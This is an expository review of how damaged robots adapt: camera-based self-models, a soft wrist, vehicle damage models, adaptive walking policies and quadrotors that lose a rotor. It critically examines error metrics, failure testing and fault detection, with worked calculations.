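Hu and colleagues' software checks for collisions while the arm makes the random movements needed for relearning. If a joint is still more than half a degree from its target after one second, the software registers a collision and stops moving the arm in that direction. This may be acceptable on an empty bench, but it detects a person only after the arm has hit them.

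### Average error and worst-case error

The image generator kept drawing the intact arm, even when the picture showed a bent one, until Lin and colleagues retrained it. With a 45-degree bend, it drew the gripper in nearly the right place both before and after retraining, with average errors of 1.78 and 1.79 pixels in images 128 pixels wide. The generator receives the gripper's target position as an input, so it can place the gripper correctly and still draw the wrong arm. An engineer who checked only the gripper would have missed the damage. Retraining on 300 movements closed only 29 percent of the gap between the original drawings and a nearly exact image of the bent arm.

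The same thing can happen with an average over the whole body. Suppose engineers check a self-model at 1,000 points spread evenly over an arm. The error is 5 mm at 950 of them and 60 mm at the other 50, which lie on a bent section near the wrist. The average error is

(950 × 5 + 50 × 60) / 1,000 = 7.75 mm

If the planner keeps the modeled arm 20 mm from every obstacle, the bent section could still go 40 mm into a shelf, because the real arm can extend 60 mm beyond the model in that direction. To prevent this, the clearance has to exceed the largest error toward the obstacle. Errors that make the model larger than the body only waste space.

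Chen and colleagues report an accuracy of about one percent of the workspace, or roughly 1 cm if the workspace is 1 m across. They compared the surfaces of the model and the real robot by averaging the distance from each point on one to the nearest point on the other. Averaging makes a local error look smaller, and using the nearest point can shrink it further, because a misplaced part of the model may lie close to a different part of the real robot.

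Image error can also understate mistakes because most of the image is background. Early in training, Hu and colleagues' network sometimes settled on predicting a completely black image. If the robot covers 8 percent of the pixels, that prediction has an error of only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the entire robot is missing. The researchers restarted the failed runs and initially focused training on the center of the image. Smaller mistakes by a trained model can be just as hard to detect from the error. If a gripper that covers 50 of the 10,000 pixels appears in the wrong place, the error rises by at most 0.01.

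Collision checks can also hide local errors. Chen and colleagues' published rule adds up the signed distances at sample points on the obstacle and reports a collision if the sum is below a small threshold. Suppose the forearm would overlap 5 of 200 sample points by 2 cm, while the other 195 points are 15 cm from the robot on average. The sum is 195 × 15 − 5 × 2 = 2,915 cm, so the rule reports no collision. A check based on the smallest value, −2 cm, would detect the overlap. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by rejecting any pose in which at least one occupied point lies inside the obstacle.

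Chen and colleagues tested their planner in simulation with an undamaged arm and a 20 cm block as the obstacle. The planner found 95 apparently collision-free paths in 100 tasks, and 92 of those paths succeeded. With only 95 paths, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 9 percent. Chen and colleagues also don't report how often a planner that ignored the block would have hit it, so it is hard to tell how much the self-model helped.

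### What a camera adds

A camera could detect the bend that the elbow's encoder missed in the earlier example. Hu and colleagues placed their camera 1 m from the robot, where each pixel of their reduced images covers about 8 mm. At that scale, the tip of the bent arm would appear about 13 pixels from its predicted position.

A bend toward the camera is harder to see, however. If the same 0.4 m outer link on an upright arm is bent 15 degrees straight toward the camera, the tip is again more than 10 cm out of place, but the link looks only 0.4 × (1 − cos 15°) = 0.014 m shorter, which is less than two pixels. Turning the base by 90 degrees would bring the whole offset into view, so here too the robot needs informative motion.

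Some surfaces may stay hidden from the camera in every pose. The density the model assigns to a hidden point doesn't affect the predicted image, so training doesn't correct it. *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) uses photographs from several viewpoints, which should leave fewer hidden surfaces, but the software must know where each one was taken.

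The software also has to separate the robot from its surroundings. Hu and colleagues painted their arms black and blue, placed them in front of a plain background and assumed that nothing else moved. Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Visual Embodiment*, built a similar arm and found that this color-based method failed in front of a cluttered, colorful background, while a network trained to recognize the robot's outline worked. Blur and image noise also sharply reduced the self-model's accuracy, but filtering the images restored most of what was lost.

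If several robots share a workspace, the software must also identify which one it is modeling. Nguyen and colleagues note that Columbia's camera models assume the robot already has this information. For humanoids, they describe a method that looks for the body whose movements follow the robot's own commands.

A camera fault can look like damage to the robot's body. If a bump turns the camera by 2 degrees, everything 1 m away appears to shift by about 3.5 cm. A robot that relearned its body from these images would move its modeled arm by the same amount, while the obstacles in its map stayed where they were. The robot could check by looking at a fixed mark on its base or on the wall. If the mark has shifted too, the camera has probably moved. This check is especially important after a collision, because an impact that bends an arm can also move the camera.

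Even a perfect camera measures a robot's shape, not its strength. Hu suggests in Columbia Engineering's article that a welding robot knocked out of alignment in a car factory could watch itself, adjust its movements and resume work without halting production. A retrained model might well guide the welding tool accurately. But if the impact also cracked the arm, the camera might miss the crack, and the arm could fail under a load it used to carry.

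### A soft wrist that adapts in about a minute

Avtges and colleagues speed up relearning by doing most of the training before the damage. Their soft wrist has six plastic lattice cylinders that lengthen or shorten when motors twist them. Its self-model estimates the forces and torques on the wrist from how far the cylinders have deformed. A camera inside the wrist tracks a printed marker to measure this deformation.

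Before deployment, the researchers recorded about six hours of data from intact and damaged cylinders. They described each cylinder's condition with 54 bits, one for each possible cut or burn. One network compressed this description into three numbers, and a second learned to predict forces from those numbers and the cylinder's deformation. After new damage, the program leaves both networks unchanged and only reweights its force predictions for 30 representative kinds of damage.

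To test adaptation, the researchers cut the lattices with scissors, melted them and glued broken struts back together. For a single cylinder, adaptation took 37 seconds, including 30 seconds of data collection, and reduced the average squared error by 87 percent compared with the model fitted before the damage. For the whole wrist, adaptation took 60 seconds of data collection and 4.5 seconds of computing. The error was 49 percent lower on average than with models fitted to the wrist in a different condition, but it still averaged 1.5 newtons, about the weight of a 150-gram object.

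The researchers then mounted the wrist on a robot arm that had to slide along a curved surface by touch. The undamaged wrist stayed in contact for 85 percent of the path. After they burned one cylinder and cut another, the wrist without adaptation soon lost contact and never reached the end. With adaptation, it stayed in contact for an average of 85 percent of the path over three trials.

A robot can press too hard if its force estimate is wrong, which can happen after a repair as easily as after damage. Avtges and colleagues measured the stiffness of one cylinder at 0.36 newtons per millimeter when new, 0.30 after a cut and 0.39 after they glued it. If the robot kept using the model of the cut cylinder after the repair, it would compress the cylinder by 10 mm to apply 3 newtons but would actually apply 3.9 newtons, 30 percent more than intended.

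The times above don't include setting up a reference for the measurements. The wrist experiments used an external force sensor and motion-tracking cameras. Avtges and colleagues suggest that a robot could pick up an object of known weight instead. This takes extra effort, but it gives the robot an independent check on its new model.

### Predicting motion from a damage report

Pokhrel and colleagues' vehicle model predicts the next half second of motion from the last two seconds of driving, the planned commands and a written description of the damage. During training, the model learns to link each description with the motion that the damage produces. A broken axle and a snapped half-shaft, for example, have different names but the same effect on how the vehicle moves.

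The researchers trained the language-based model on a full-size vehicle in a simulator, which also supplied the damage reports. Overall, the model's average squared error was 0.50, compared with 2.59 for ANYCAR, an adaptive driving model that had learned only from healthy vehicles. This matches the 81 percent reduction mentioned earlier. For a vehicle with a broken axle, ANYCAR's error was 1.73 after retraining on 10 minutes of new driving, while the language-based model's error was 0.26 without any such retraining.

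Much of this advantage probably doesn't come from the damage reports. Pokhrel and colleagues also tested a simpler network trained only on healthy vehicles. On undamaged vehicles, where there was no damage to report, the language-based model's error was 67 percent lower than the simpler network's (0.45 compared with 1.38). This is almost the same as the 69 percent reduction across all conditions. The language-based model's design and more varied training data may explain most of the difference.

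A separate test with wrong descriptions supports this. The table shows how the average error changed when the report listed a damaged vehicle as healthy.

| Actual damage | Correct description | "No damage" |
|---|---|---|
| Broken axle | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Several effects of a fall | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Several tires and suspensions | 0.19 | 0.22 |

The model probably infers much of the damage from the last two seconds of driving, so a missing report does little harm on average. But the errors varied widely between runs.

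This test mixed up categories of damage but not the left and right sides of the vehicle, which could be more dangerous. Suppose a punctured tire pulls a vehicle 2 degrees to the left per meter, as in the earlier example, but the damage report given to the planner names the opposite tire. If the model follows the report, it will predict a pull to the right, and the planner will steer left to correct it. The vehicle would then turn 4 degrees per meter and end up about 3.4 m off its line after 10 m, twice as far as with no correction.

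For the physical tests, the researchers removed either a wheel or the foam inside one tire of a one-tenth-scale vehicle. The model had larger relative errors than in simulation but still made the best predictions for most directions of motion. The researchers didn't test whether a damaged vehicle could use these predictions to drive safely.

### Missing uncertainty estimates

A planner could keep a greater distance from obstacles if the self-model indicated where it was likely to be wrong. None of the models from 2021 onward provides a tested estimate of its own error. Hu and colleagues' model gives each point a density between 0 and 1, but nobody checked whether this works as a probability, so that the robot occupies 80 percent of the points with a density of 0.8. The soft wrist's program combines its 30 predictions into one. Their spread reflects how differently various kinds of damage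 would affect the force, not how uncertain the final estimate is.

One solution is to train several networks on different samples of the new data and measure how much they disagree, much as the Cornell robot did with its 15 candidate bodies. In both cases, low disagreement is weak evidence of accuracy. A camera that had moved would cause errors in all the networks.

The robot could also set aside some poses of the damaged body for testing. It would compare the predicted and observed shape in each one and base its clearance on the largest error. A safety filter could use the same error to limit the robot's commands. Even if the error stays below 30 mm in 50 randomly chosen test poses, it could still exceed 30 mm in about 6 percent of all poses. Lowering that figure to 1 percent would take about 300 test poses, all with errors below 30 mm. Chen and colleagues needed 8 seconds per pose. At that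 rate, the damaged arm would have to move for 40 minutes before its planner could rely on the new clearance.

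## Walking policies that adjust to a changed body

A walking robot that loses a leg can't spend 40 minutes checking a new body model. If its center of mass is 0.3 m above the ground and it starts to tip over its feet, a 2-degree lean grows to 20 degrees in about half a second. Some walking policies therefore learn entirely in advance, on many different bodies in simulation. While the robot walks, they infer its current body from recent commands and motion.

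### Rapid Motor Adaptation

*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) introduced Rapid Motor Adaptation, a method which later work followed. The robot was the A1, which weighs 12 kg and has four legs and 12 motors.

Training has two stages. In the first, the simulator supplies 17 numbers that describe physical properties: the load's size and position (three), the strength of each motor (twelve), the floor's friction (one) and the terrain's height (one). A small network, the encoder, compresses them into a code of eight numbers. The walking policy receives this code along with the robot's current state and its previous command. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by rewarding good results, trains the encoder and the policy together, so the code keeps the information that helps the robot walk.

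A real robot has no direct access to its own motor strength, so in the second stage an adaptation module learns to estimate the same code from the last half second of states and commands. This is possible because a weak motor or a heavy load changes how far a joint moves for a given command. The module trains on walks controlled by its own estimates, which are poor at first, so it learns from stumbles as well as smooth walking. On the real robot, it updates the code 10 times a second while the policy issues commands 100 times a second. The weights of both networks stay fixed.

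In simulated tests slightly beyond the training conditions, the robot succeeded in 73.5 percent of episodes, compared with 76.2 percent when given the true code and 52.1 percent without the adaptation module. A version that estimated the 17 properties themselves succeeded in 56.5 percent. Kumar and colleagues argue that the code doesn't have to be physically correct as long as it leads to the right action. That is convenient for walking, but it means an engineer can't check the code against the robot's actual body.

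The code also reflects both the body and the ground, so a change in it does not show that the robot is damaged. When the real robot stepped onto oily plastic, at least two of the code's eight numbers changed and stayed changed while the surface was slippery. Kumar and colleagues varied motor strength by only 10 percent in either direction during training, so their results apply to loads, terrain and mild wear, not to a dead motor or a lost leg.

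### LocoFormer

At the robotics company Skild AI, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) tried much larger changes to the body in *LocoFormer*. Their policy is a single Transformer, the type of network used in large language models, which takes the history of observations and commands and outputs the next joint positions. It has no separate code or adaptation module. They trained it on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. The robots' joints, masses and motor settings varied widely.

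The network reads its history in segments of 128 time steps, and each layer can also use information from the previous segment. A six-layer version can therefore use up to (6 + 1) × 128 = 896 steps of history, or about 18 seconds.

During training, the simulated robot often gets several attempts in a row, and its memory carries over from one to the next. Training maximizes the total reward across attempts, so the policy can learn to use information from an early fall to walk better later. But the simulated robot starts each attempt with no damage from earlier falls. A real fall can break a second leg, and the reward doesn't account for that damage.

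Liu and colleagues tested LocoFormer on simulated versions of ten commercial and research robots that it had never controlled, using 1,000 environments for each. They scored it by its average progress toward a goal, from 0 to 1. TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles, was the hardest for LocoFormer to control without practice.

| Policy | All ten robots | TRON1 |
|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, no practice | 0.96 | 0.87 |
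| LocoFormer, 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Short memory, but given the body's geometry | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Older type of memory network (GRU) | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Policy trained on the robot in question | 0.99 | 1.00 |

These robots were intact, so the scores measure how well the policy handles an unfamiliar design, not an injury. Average progress also doesn't show how failures were distributed. A score of 0.96 could mean that every run ended just short of the goal, or that 4 percent of runs made no progress and the rest reached it. In the second case the standard deviation would be √(0.96 × 0.04) = 0.196, which is close to the published 0.19, so about one run in 25 probably failed almost completely.

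The damage tests used real robots:

| Change | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| One knee locked by software | Tipped forward | Walked on three legs after 2–3 seconds |
| Lower legs cut off | Stepped in place | Walked with large thigh swings after 7–8 seconds |
| Stilts attached to the legs | Took a few unsteady steps | Walked steadily |
| Wheels disabled by software | Could no longer roll | Switched to walking |
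| Only the hind legs active, no ankle motors | Fell | Walked on the third attempt |

None of the generated robots had three legs, so the locked knee was a real departure from the training. The tests show that recovery is possible, but Liu and colleagues don't report how many times they tried each change or how often the robot recovered, so the likelihood of recovery is unknown. The adaptation time for the cut legs is also uncertain, because a figure caption gives it as tens of seconds.

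Skild AI's *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025) describes the same demonstrations for a general audience. It adds that a robot using a controller trained for one robot flipped over after losing its lower legs, again without reporting the number of trials. It presents the two-legged test as a surprise in which the model "decides" to treat a four-legged robot as a small humanoid, whereas Liu and colleagues write that they ran the robot as a biped by activating only its rear legs.

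About a year after LocoFormer, Skild AI introduced S1, a model that also learns from examples in its memory. Its first published results are from tests of handling objects after the model is shown a video of the task, so they don't fill the gap in the walking tests.

### Modular machines that lose whole legs

Engineers at Northwestern University built robots from modular legs that can each roll or jump alone. Each module weighs about 1.4 kg and consists of two 24 cm links joined by a sphere that contains a motor, a battery and a computer. Five modules bolted together make a four-legged robot with a movable spine.

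In *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs*, Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025) used simulation to prepare this robot for amputation. They trained separate expert policies for the intact robot, for robots missing one leg or both hind legs, and for a single module. They then trained one Transformer to imitate all the experts, using about 360 million recorded time steps. The Transformer's input covers the last three seconds of motion and doesn't specify which modules are still attached.

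Howard (2026), in *This terrifying, AI-designed robot will never stop chasing you*, writes that the robots can "figure out new ways of moving" after losing a limb. Northwestern University's *evolved robots are born to run and refuse to die* (2026) describes them as able to adapt, recover and survive. In the main tests, though, the expert policies had already been trained with the same legs missing, and only the exact point of the cut was new.

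In some simulated tests, the researchers went further, removing two diagonally opposite legs or three legs, or leaving dead modules attached as passive weight. The policy almost always outperformed the robot's original walking policy, but the original was easy to outperform because it had never trained on any amputation. The researchers measured distance and speed rather than falls or collisions.

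The detached leg is also a hazard. The policy doesn't detect that a module has come off, so it keeps sending commands to it, and loose modules in the training data roll on their own. After an accident, the 1.4 kg leg could therefore roll toward someone's feet, and a safety test that tracks only the main body would miss it.

Yu and colleagues say the design has no single point of failure, but in their experiments a remote computer calculated the commands and sent them over Wi-Fi. They expect the basic walking, jumping and self-righting policies to fit on a module's own chip, but they don't say this about the much larger network that handles amputations.

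### Fixed software, changing behavior

All three systems finish learning before the damage happens.

| System | Learned in advance | Changes after damage | History used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | Policy and adaptation module | Code of eight numbers | 0.5 seconds |
| LocoFormer | One network, from generated robots | Activity inside the network | Up to about 18 seconds |
| Modular machines | One network, from expert policies | Activity inside the network | 3 seconds |

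The network on NASA's F-15 changed its weights in flight, and engineers could log and cap each weight. These walking policies keep their weights fixed, so a checksum that compares the installed software with the approved version would give the same result before and after an amputation. The robot's behavior can still change, because each command depends on recent history as well as the weights. Two identical robots in the same pose can move differently because one of them stumbled five seconds ago.

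Fixed weights make testing easier in one respect, because these policies depend on a limited stretch of the past, while the F-15's weights could reflect everything since the last reset. Engineers can clear the memory, replay a recorded fall and study how the policy responds, or simulate the whole adaptation thousands of times before switching on the robot.

The limited memory is also a safety risk. Suppose LocoFormer's robot loses a leg, learns to walk on three and then stands still for a minute. Its memory no longer contains any steps taken with the damaged body, so it may tip forward again when it sets off, this time perhaps at the top of a staircase.

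The training conditions also don't reliably show where the robot is safe. A robot using Rapid Motor Adaptation carried 12 kg with a high success rate, though its training loads went only up to 6 kg, and a robot controlled by LocoFormer walked on three legs. Yet a policy can fail on bodies well inside its training range, and training on more varied bodies doesn't guarantee success on new ones. *OmniAct* (2026), which presents one policy for a million robot bodies, reports 63.0 percent success in simulation on bodies excluded from training. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) warns that learned policies are typically robust only under the conditions they were trained in.

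Even 100,000 robots cover little of what can go wrong. If each of 12 joints can be working, locked or limp, there are 3¹² = 531,441 combinations, before counting differences in the angle at which a joint locks, the load or the floor. Establishing which conditions a policy can handle takes tests, not just a list of its training ranges.

### An estimate that engineers can read

The estimate of the body can also be explicit. *PolyMorph* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) gives its policy a description of the robot's joints and links, and the same policy controls robots with two, three or four legs. If an accident changed the body, though, the description would be wrong until someone corrected it.

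In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) have the robot correct part of the description of its own body. A module uses the last 20 time steps to estimate each joint's range and torque limit and the mass of the trunk. In simulation, the estimates settled within 0.4 seconds of a sudden change, and the robot walked much better than with a policy that mapped history directly to commands. A real Unitree Go2 kept walking with one leg fully locked and with a 5 kg load, while policies without adaptation failed.

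This seems to contradict Kumar and colleagues, whose robot did worse when it estimated physical properties directly. But they tried to recover 17 properties, some of which may affect the motion in the same way. Li and colleagues tested just two kinds of change, and a short list of clearly distinguishable properties is easier to estimate.

An engineer can check such an estimate against the robot, and a planner could use it to avoid movements that the locked leg can't make. But the list has no entry for a missing foot, so the module would have to represent that damage as some mixture of stiff joints and altered mass, much as the Cornell robot would represent a bent leg as a short one.

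### Injecting faults across a grid

The most direct test is to damage the robot, or imitate damage, and see what it does. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026), which trains a 68 kg robot to cope with sudden power loss, lists the faults that researchers study most often: a joint locks, or its motor loses some or all of its power, which can leave the joint swinging freely. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) tests four conditions in simulation and on hardware: no fault, a failed left front leg, a failed left hind leg, and two failed hind legs. *FT-WBC* (2026) notes that many such methods cover only a limited or predefined set of faults.

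Testing every combination of fault, load and floor surface quickly becomes impractical on a real robot. Suppose each of 12 joints can go limp, lose half its strength or lock at one of five angles, for a total of 84 single faults. With three loads and four floor surfaces, there are 1,008 combinations, and one two-minute trial of each would take about 34 hours. Two faults at once, on different joints, give 38,808 combinations and 54 days of nonstop testing. Engineers would therefore run all the combinations in simulation and test the real robot only on those with the worst results, plus a random sample of the others to check the simulator.

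The timing of the fault matters as much as its type. A leg that locks in the air is a smaller problem than one that gives way while carrying weight. Each trial should also begin with the robot walking normally rather than already damaged, because the most dangerous moment is when the fault occurs and the policy's memory is still full of healthy steps.

A grid is a good way to find weak spots, and engineers can then retrain the policy or restrict the robot's speed. It doesn't cover faults that nobody put in the simulator, such as a cracked leg that bends only under load or a loose cable that catches on the other legs.

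### How many trials are enough?

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, this chance must be no more than 5 percent when p is 0.01:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The robot therefore needs 299 trials without a failure. If engineers plan from the start to allow one failure, it needs 473 trials.

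Small experiments support much weaker claims. Kumar and colleagues report a 100 percent success rate on a foam mattress, but they ran only five trials, so the result is compatible with a failure rate as high as 45 percent.

The result of the 300 trials also applies only to the mixture of damage that the engineers sampled. Suppose they test locked and limp joints, and the true failure rate for those faults is 1 percent. If 5 percent of damaged robots in the field have instead lost a foot, and half of those fall, the overall failure rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 50% = 3.45 percent, over three times the rate for the tested faults.

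A sample of trials can miss a rare fault entirely. If one kind of damage makes up 0.5 percent of trials and always makes the robot fall, there is a 22 percent chance that 299 trials won't include it. The claim that the overall failure rate is below 1 percent could still be true, but a robot with that damage would always fall and could hurt someone standing next to it. To make the same claim for each of the 1,008 combinations in the grid, engineers would need more than 300,000 trials. That is feasible in simulation but not on a real robot, and the reality gap limits how well simulated results apply to a real one.

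Engineers also have to say how long a trial lasts. A robot with a 1 percent chance of falling in each ten-second stretch has about a 45 percent chance of falling within ten minutes.

### Reading the hidden estimate

A probe is a second network trained to estimate physical properties from the activity inside a policy. *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* (2020) describes one for a two-legged robot. The probe was trained on 40,000 pairs of internal states and true physical properties. It could roughly estimate most of these properties, even when the walking policy had trained without any variation in them.

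This result is a reason for caution about probes, because a network can contain information that doesn't affect what the robot does. A probe might correctly indicate a weak left knee while the policy keeps putting full weight on it. A stronger test would be to alter the network's activity in an undamaged robot until the probe indicated a weak knee, then check whether the robot started putting less weight on that leg.

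Different bodies can also produce the same activity. A robot whose motors have lost 20 percent of their strength accelerates like an undamaged robot that is 25 percent heavier, because 0.8/1 = 1/1.25. A probe that outputs only one estimate may report a mix of the two, such as motors at 90 percent strength and 12.5 percent extra mass, which fits the motion equally well but describes neither robot. The difference matters in a collision because the heavier robot hits with 25 percent more energy at the same speed.

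Zhang, Zhang and Mueller (2026), in *Interpreting Control Latents for System Identification via Conditional Flow Matching*, decode a drone policy's hidden code into many possible drones instead of one. They trained the decoder on 20,000 pairs of codes and physical properties. Engineers can simulate the decoded drones and compare their motion with the real drone's. In tests with random disturbing forces, the simulated drones closely predicted how the sideways tracking error developed.

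A walking robot could use the same approach to plan for the worst body in the group. In the example above, it would assume the extra weight when estimating the force of a collision and the weak motors when deciding whether it could climb a step. This protects the robot only if the group includes something close to its real body, and a decoder trained only on masses and motor strengths can't generate a body with a missing foot.

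### Recognizing an unfamiliar body

Another option is an alarm that detects when the body is unlike any in the training data. It could compare the policy's internal activity with activity recorded during training. Liu and colleagues found that LocoFormer's activity formed distinct clusters for four humanoid designs, so activity far from every known cluster might indicate an unfamiliar body. A separate network could instead learn to predict how the training robots move and raise the alarm when its prediction error grows.

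However, an alarm of this kind detects unfamiliarity rather than danger. It would probably go off when LocoFormer walks successfully on three legs, and it could stay silent when the policy fails on a familiar body. It could also miss an unfamiliar body if the network's activity resembles its activity on a known one. Engineers could measure how well the alarm predicts falls by leaving whole categories of damage out of the training data, introducing them later, and recording how many falls the alarm preceded and by how long.

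Speed is a harder problem, because LocoFormer's clusters took about five seconds to become distinct, ten times as long as the half-second fall in the earlier example. A more sensitive alarm would react sooner but also cause false alarms. At 50 checks per second, one false alarm per thousand checks would interrupt the robot every 20 seconds on average.

A robot can monitor some limits of its training data without a body model. Kumar and colleagues ended each simulated run when the robot rolled more than about 23 degrees, pitched more than about 11, or let its body sink below 28 cm, so their policy had no practice beyond those limits. A tilt sensor can detect when the robot crosses the first two. In the half-second fall, though, the robot would pass 11 degrees only about a tenth of a second before it reached 20. That may leave enough time to relax the motors and soften the landing, but probably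 not to prevent the fall.

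## Drones that lose a rotor

A walking robot that can't prevent a fall can relax its motors to soften the landing, but a drone that does the same drops out of the air. Quadrotors, the most popular type of drone, have four rotors and no spare, so losing one changes what the drone can physically do. It may have only a few tenths of a second to respond.

### Why three rotors can't hold a heading

Each rotor pushes the drone up and also twists it in the direction opposite to the rotor's own spin. Rotors 1 and 3 sit opposite each other and turn one way, while rotors 2 and 4 turn the other way. If f is the thrust of each rotor, a steady hover has to meet three conditions:

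- f₁ = f₃ and f₂ = f₄, or the drone tips over.
- f₁ + f₃ = f₂ + f₄, or it spins.
- f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₄ = weight, or it climbs or falls.

If rotor 4 fails, f₄ is zero, so f₂ has to be zero too. The second condition then requires f₁ + f₃ = 0, which leaves no thrust to carry the drone's weight. No controller can overcome this limit, because it comes from the drone's body.

In 2014, Mueller and D'Andrea, in *Stability and control of a quadrocopter*, dropped the second condition and let the drone spin. The spin speeds up until air resistance balances the twist from the rotors:

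spin rate = κ(f₁ − f₂ + f₃ − f₄) / γ

Here κ is the twist per newton of thrust (0.0169 for their 0.5 kg drone) and γ is the air resistance to spinning (0.00275). They chose thrusts of 2.05 N for rotors 1 and 3 and 1.02 N for rotor 2, which makes the drone spin at 18.9 radians per second, or three turns a second.

Rotor 2 can push without tipping the drone over because the drone is spinning. *Fault Tolerant Control of Multirotor UAV for Piloted Outdoor Flights* (2020) explains that the remaining rotors can correct the tilt in only one direction, but that direction rotates with the drone, so the uncorrected errors cancel over each turn. The controller steers by tilting the drone's spin axis.

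In the test, the drone was hovering at 2 m when the researchers disabled one rotor. It used two opposite rotors to build up its spin, and the new controller took over after 0.62 seconds. The drone held its position, moved 1 m sideways and landed softly. The failing rotor was specified in the software in advance, so the test involved no detection delay.

The spin also made the self-model less accurate. The real drone turned at about 14 radians per second instead of the predicted 19. When it flew on only two rotors, it stayed about 2.4 m below its target height, and Mueller and D'Andrea concluded that the propellers produced much less thrust than expected when the body was spinning fast. Those propellers were undamaged, but the model described how they performed on a body that wasn't spinning.

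### How much control remains

Each rotor on this drone can produce at most 3.8 N of thrust, and the drone weighs 4.9 N. It can fly on two opposite rotors, which together produce up to 7.6 N, but no software can keep it in the air on one. Mueller and D'Andrea showed one-rotor flight only in a simulation that doubled the thrust limit.

A drone that can still hover has also lost much of its ability to maneuver. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments*, have their route planner recalculate the acceleration limit after a failure. It cautiously assumes that the rotor opposite the failed one contributes nothing. Without air resistance or a safety factor, the greatest sideways acceleration at constant height is

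a = √(T² − (mg)²) / m

where T is the total thrust available, m the mass and g the acceleration of gravity. For Mueller and D'Andrea's drone, this falls from 28.8 to 11.6 m/s². From 10 m/s, the shortest stopping distance grows from 1.7 to 4.3 m, even before counting the time the drone needs to tilt. A planner that kept the old limit could choose routes that no controller could follow.

### Flying with onboard sensors

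Mueller and D'Andrea relied on external cameras to measure the drone's position. sUAS News' *Onboard quadrocopter failsafe* (2014) describes a later version that needed only the drone's own rotation sensors and a human pilot. Blinking lights on the arms marked an artificial heading, so the pilot could steer with the usual stick movements while the drone spun.

In *Autonomous Quadrotor Flight despite Rotor Failure with Onboard Vision Sensors*, Sun, Cioffi and colleagues (2021) flew a damaged drone without a pilot or external cameras. The drone spun at over 20 radians per second, which added errors of up to 1 g to its accelerometer readings. Software normally averages these readings to work out which way is down, so the researchers corrected them by calculating the acceleration that the spin should cause. The spin also blurred the camera images, since a drone turning at 20 radians per second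 rotates almost 14 degrees during a 12-millisecond exposure.

They compared an ordinary camera with an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking whole pictures. The table gives the damaged drone's average position error as it tried to hover.

| Light level | Ordinary camera | Event camera |
|---|---|---|
| 500 lux (bright office) | 0.50 m | 0.48 m |
| 100 lux | 0.93 m | 0.42 m |
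| 50 lux | Crashed | 0.58 m |
| 10 lux | Crashed | 0.89 m |
| 1 lux | Failed | Failed |

A room bright enough for an intact drone may be too dark for the same drone after it loses a rotor, so the tested operating limits for the damaged drone have to include the light level.

Sun and colleagues switched off the rotor themselves and assumed that the controller had information about the failure. *Nonlinear MPC for Quadrotor Fault-Tolerant Control* (2021) made the same assumption. In that study, the researchers also triggered the failure by hand, and the drone settled into a steady spin within 2 seconds.

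### Detecting the failure

Zhou and colleagues' drone has to detect the failure itself. Its software flags a motor as failed when the motor turns at 20 percent of the commanded speed or less. A motor can still turn normally after its propeller has come off, so the software also compares the thrust that the motor speeds should produce with the drone's measured acceleration. It flags a propeller as lost when the missing thrust exceeds 80 percent of a rotor's maximum.

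The propeller check is slower, probably in part because of how the researchers defined the threshold. A rotor in a gentle hover runs well below its maximum thrust, so the missing thrust can't reach 80 percent of that maximum until the controller has sped up the motor to try to lift that corner.

During takeoff, a third check triggers the alarm if the drone suddenly accelerates sideways or starts to rotate. In simulation, Zhou and colleagues compared their system with an earlier detector, which they paired with the same kind of controller. Each of the first four rows covers 20 flights per method.

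| Failure | Delay, Zhou and colleagues | Success | Delay, earlier detector | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller lost in hover | 0.105 s | 100% | 0.216 s | 100% |
| Motor stopped in hover | 0.032 s | 100% | 0.207 s | 100% |
| Propeller lost on a curved path | 0.184 s | 90% | 0.253 s | 60% |
| Motor stopped on a curved path | 0.028 s | 100% | 0.225 s | 70% |
| Either failure during takeoff | 0.020 s | Recovered | 0.190–0.195 s | Crashed |

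A delay of 0.2 seconds did no harm in hover, but it often led to failure on a curved path and caused a crash during takeoff. In the first four rows, neither detector missed a failure or raised a false alarm, so even a correct alarm didn't guarantee recovery.

In a test, a researcher used a wooden stick to jam a propeller on a drone hovering at 1.0 m. The software detected the stopped motor within 27 milliseconds, but the drone sank to 0.45 m before climbing back to 1.0 m, spinning at 11 radians per second. Plates on its landing gear slowed the spin enough for a laser scanner to map the surroundings. With a failed rotor, the drone also flew through a forest at 0.8 m/s, passing through a gap less than 1 m wide. These flights show that a drone can navigate after losing a rotor, but there were too few to estimate how often it would fail.

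### Adapting without being told

A learned policy can respond to a rotor failure without a separate fault detector. In *Learning-Based Passive Fault-Tolerant Control of a Quadrotor with Rotor Failure*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained four small controller networks, one for each rotor's failure, and a selector network that sets the weight given to each controller. The selector infers the fault from the mismatch between commanded thrust and measured motion. In simulation, conventional controllers with a detector reacted about 0.1 seconds late, and the drone tilted further than it did under the learned policy.

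Chen and colleagues also simulated 10,000 failures of random severity. They report that the policy controlled the drone in most of them but give no success rate. On a real drone that lost one rotor completely, the largest position error was 0.31 m, though the flights were slow and external cameras supplied the drone's position.

The researchers trained the selector's weights to match the failed rotor, which suggests that a monitor could use them to diagnose the failure. But removing this part of the training hardly changed the policy's performance, so flying well is not evidence that the selector has identified the right rotor.

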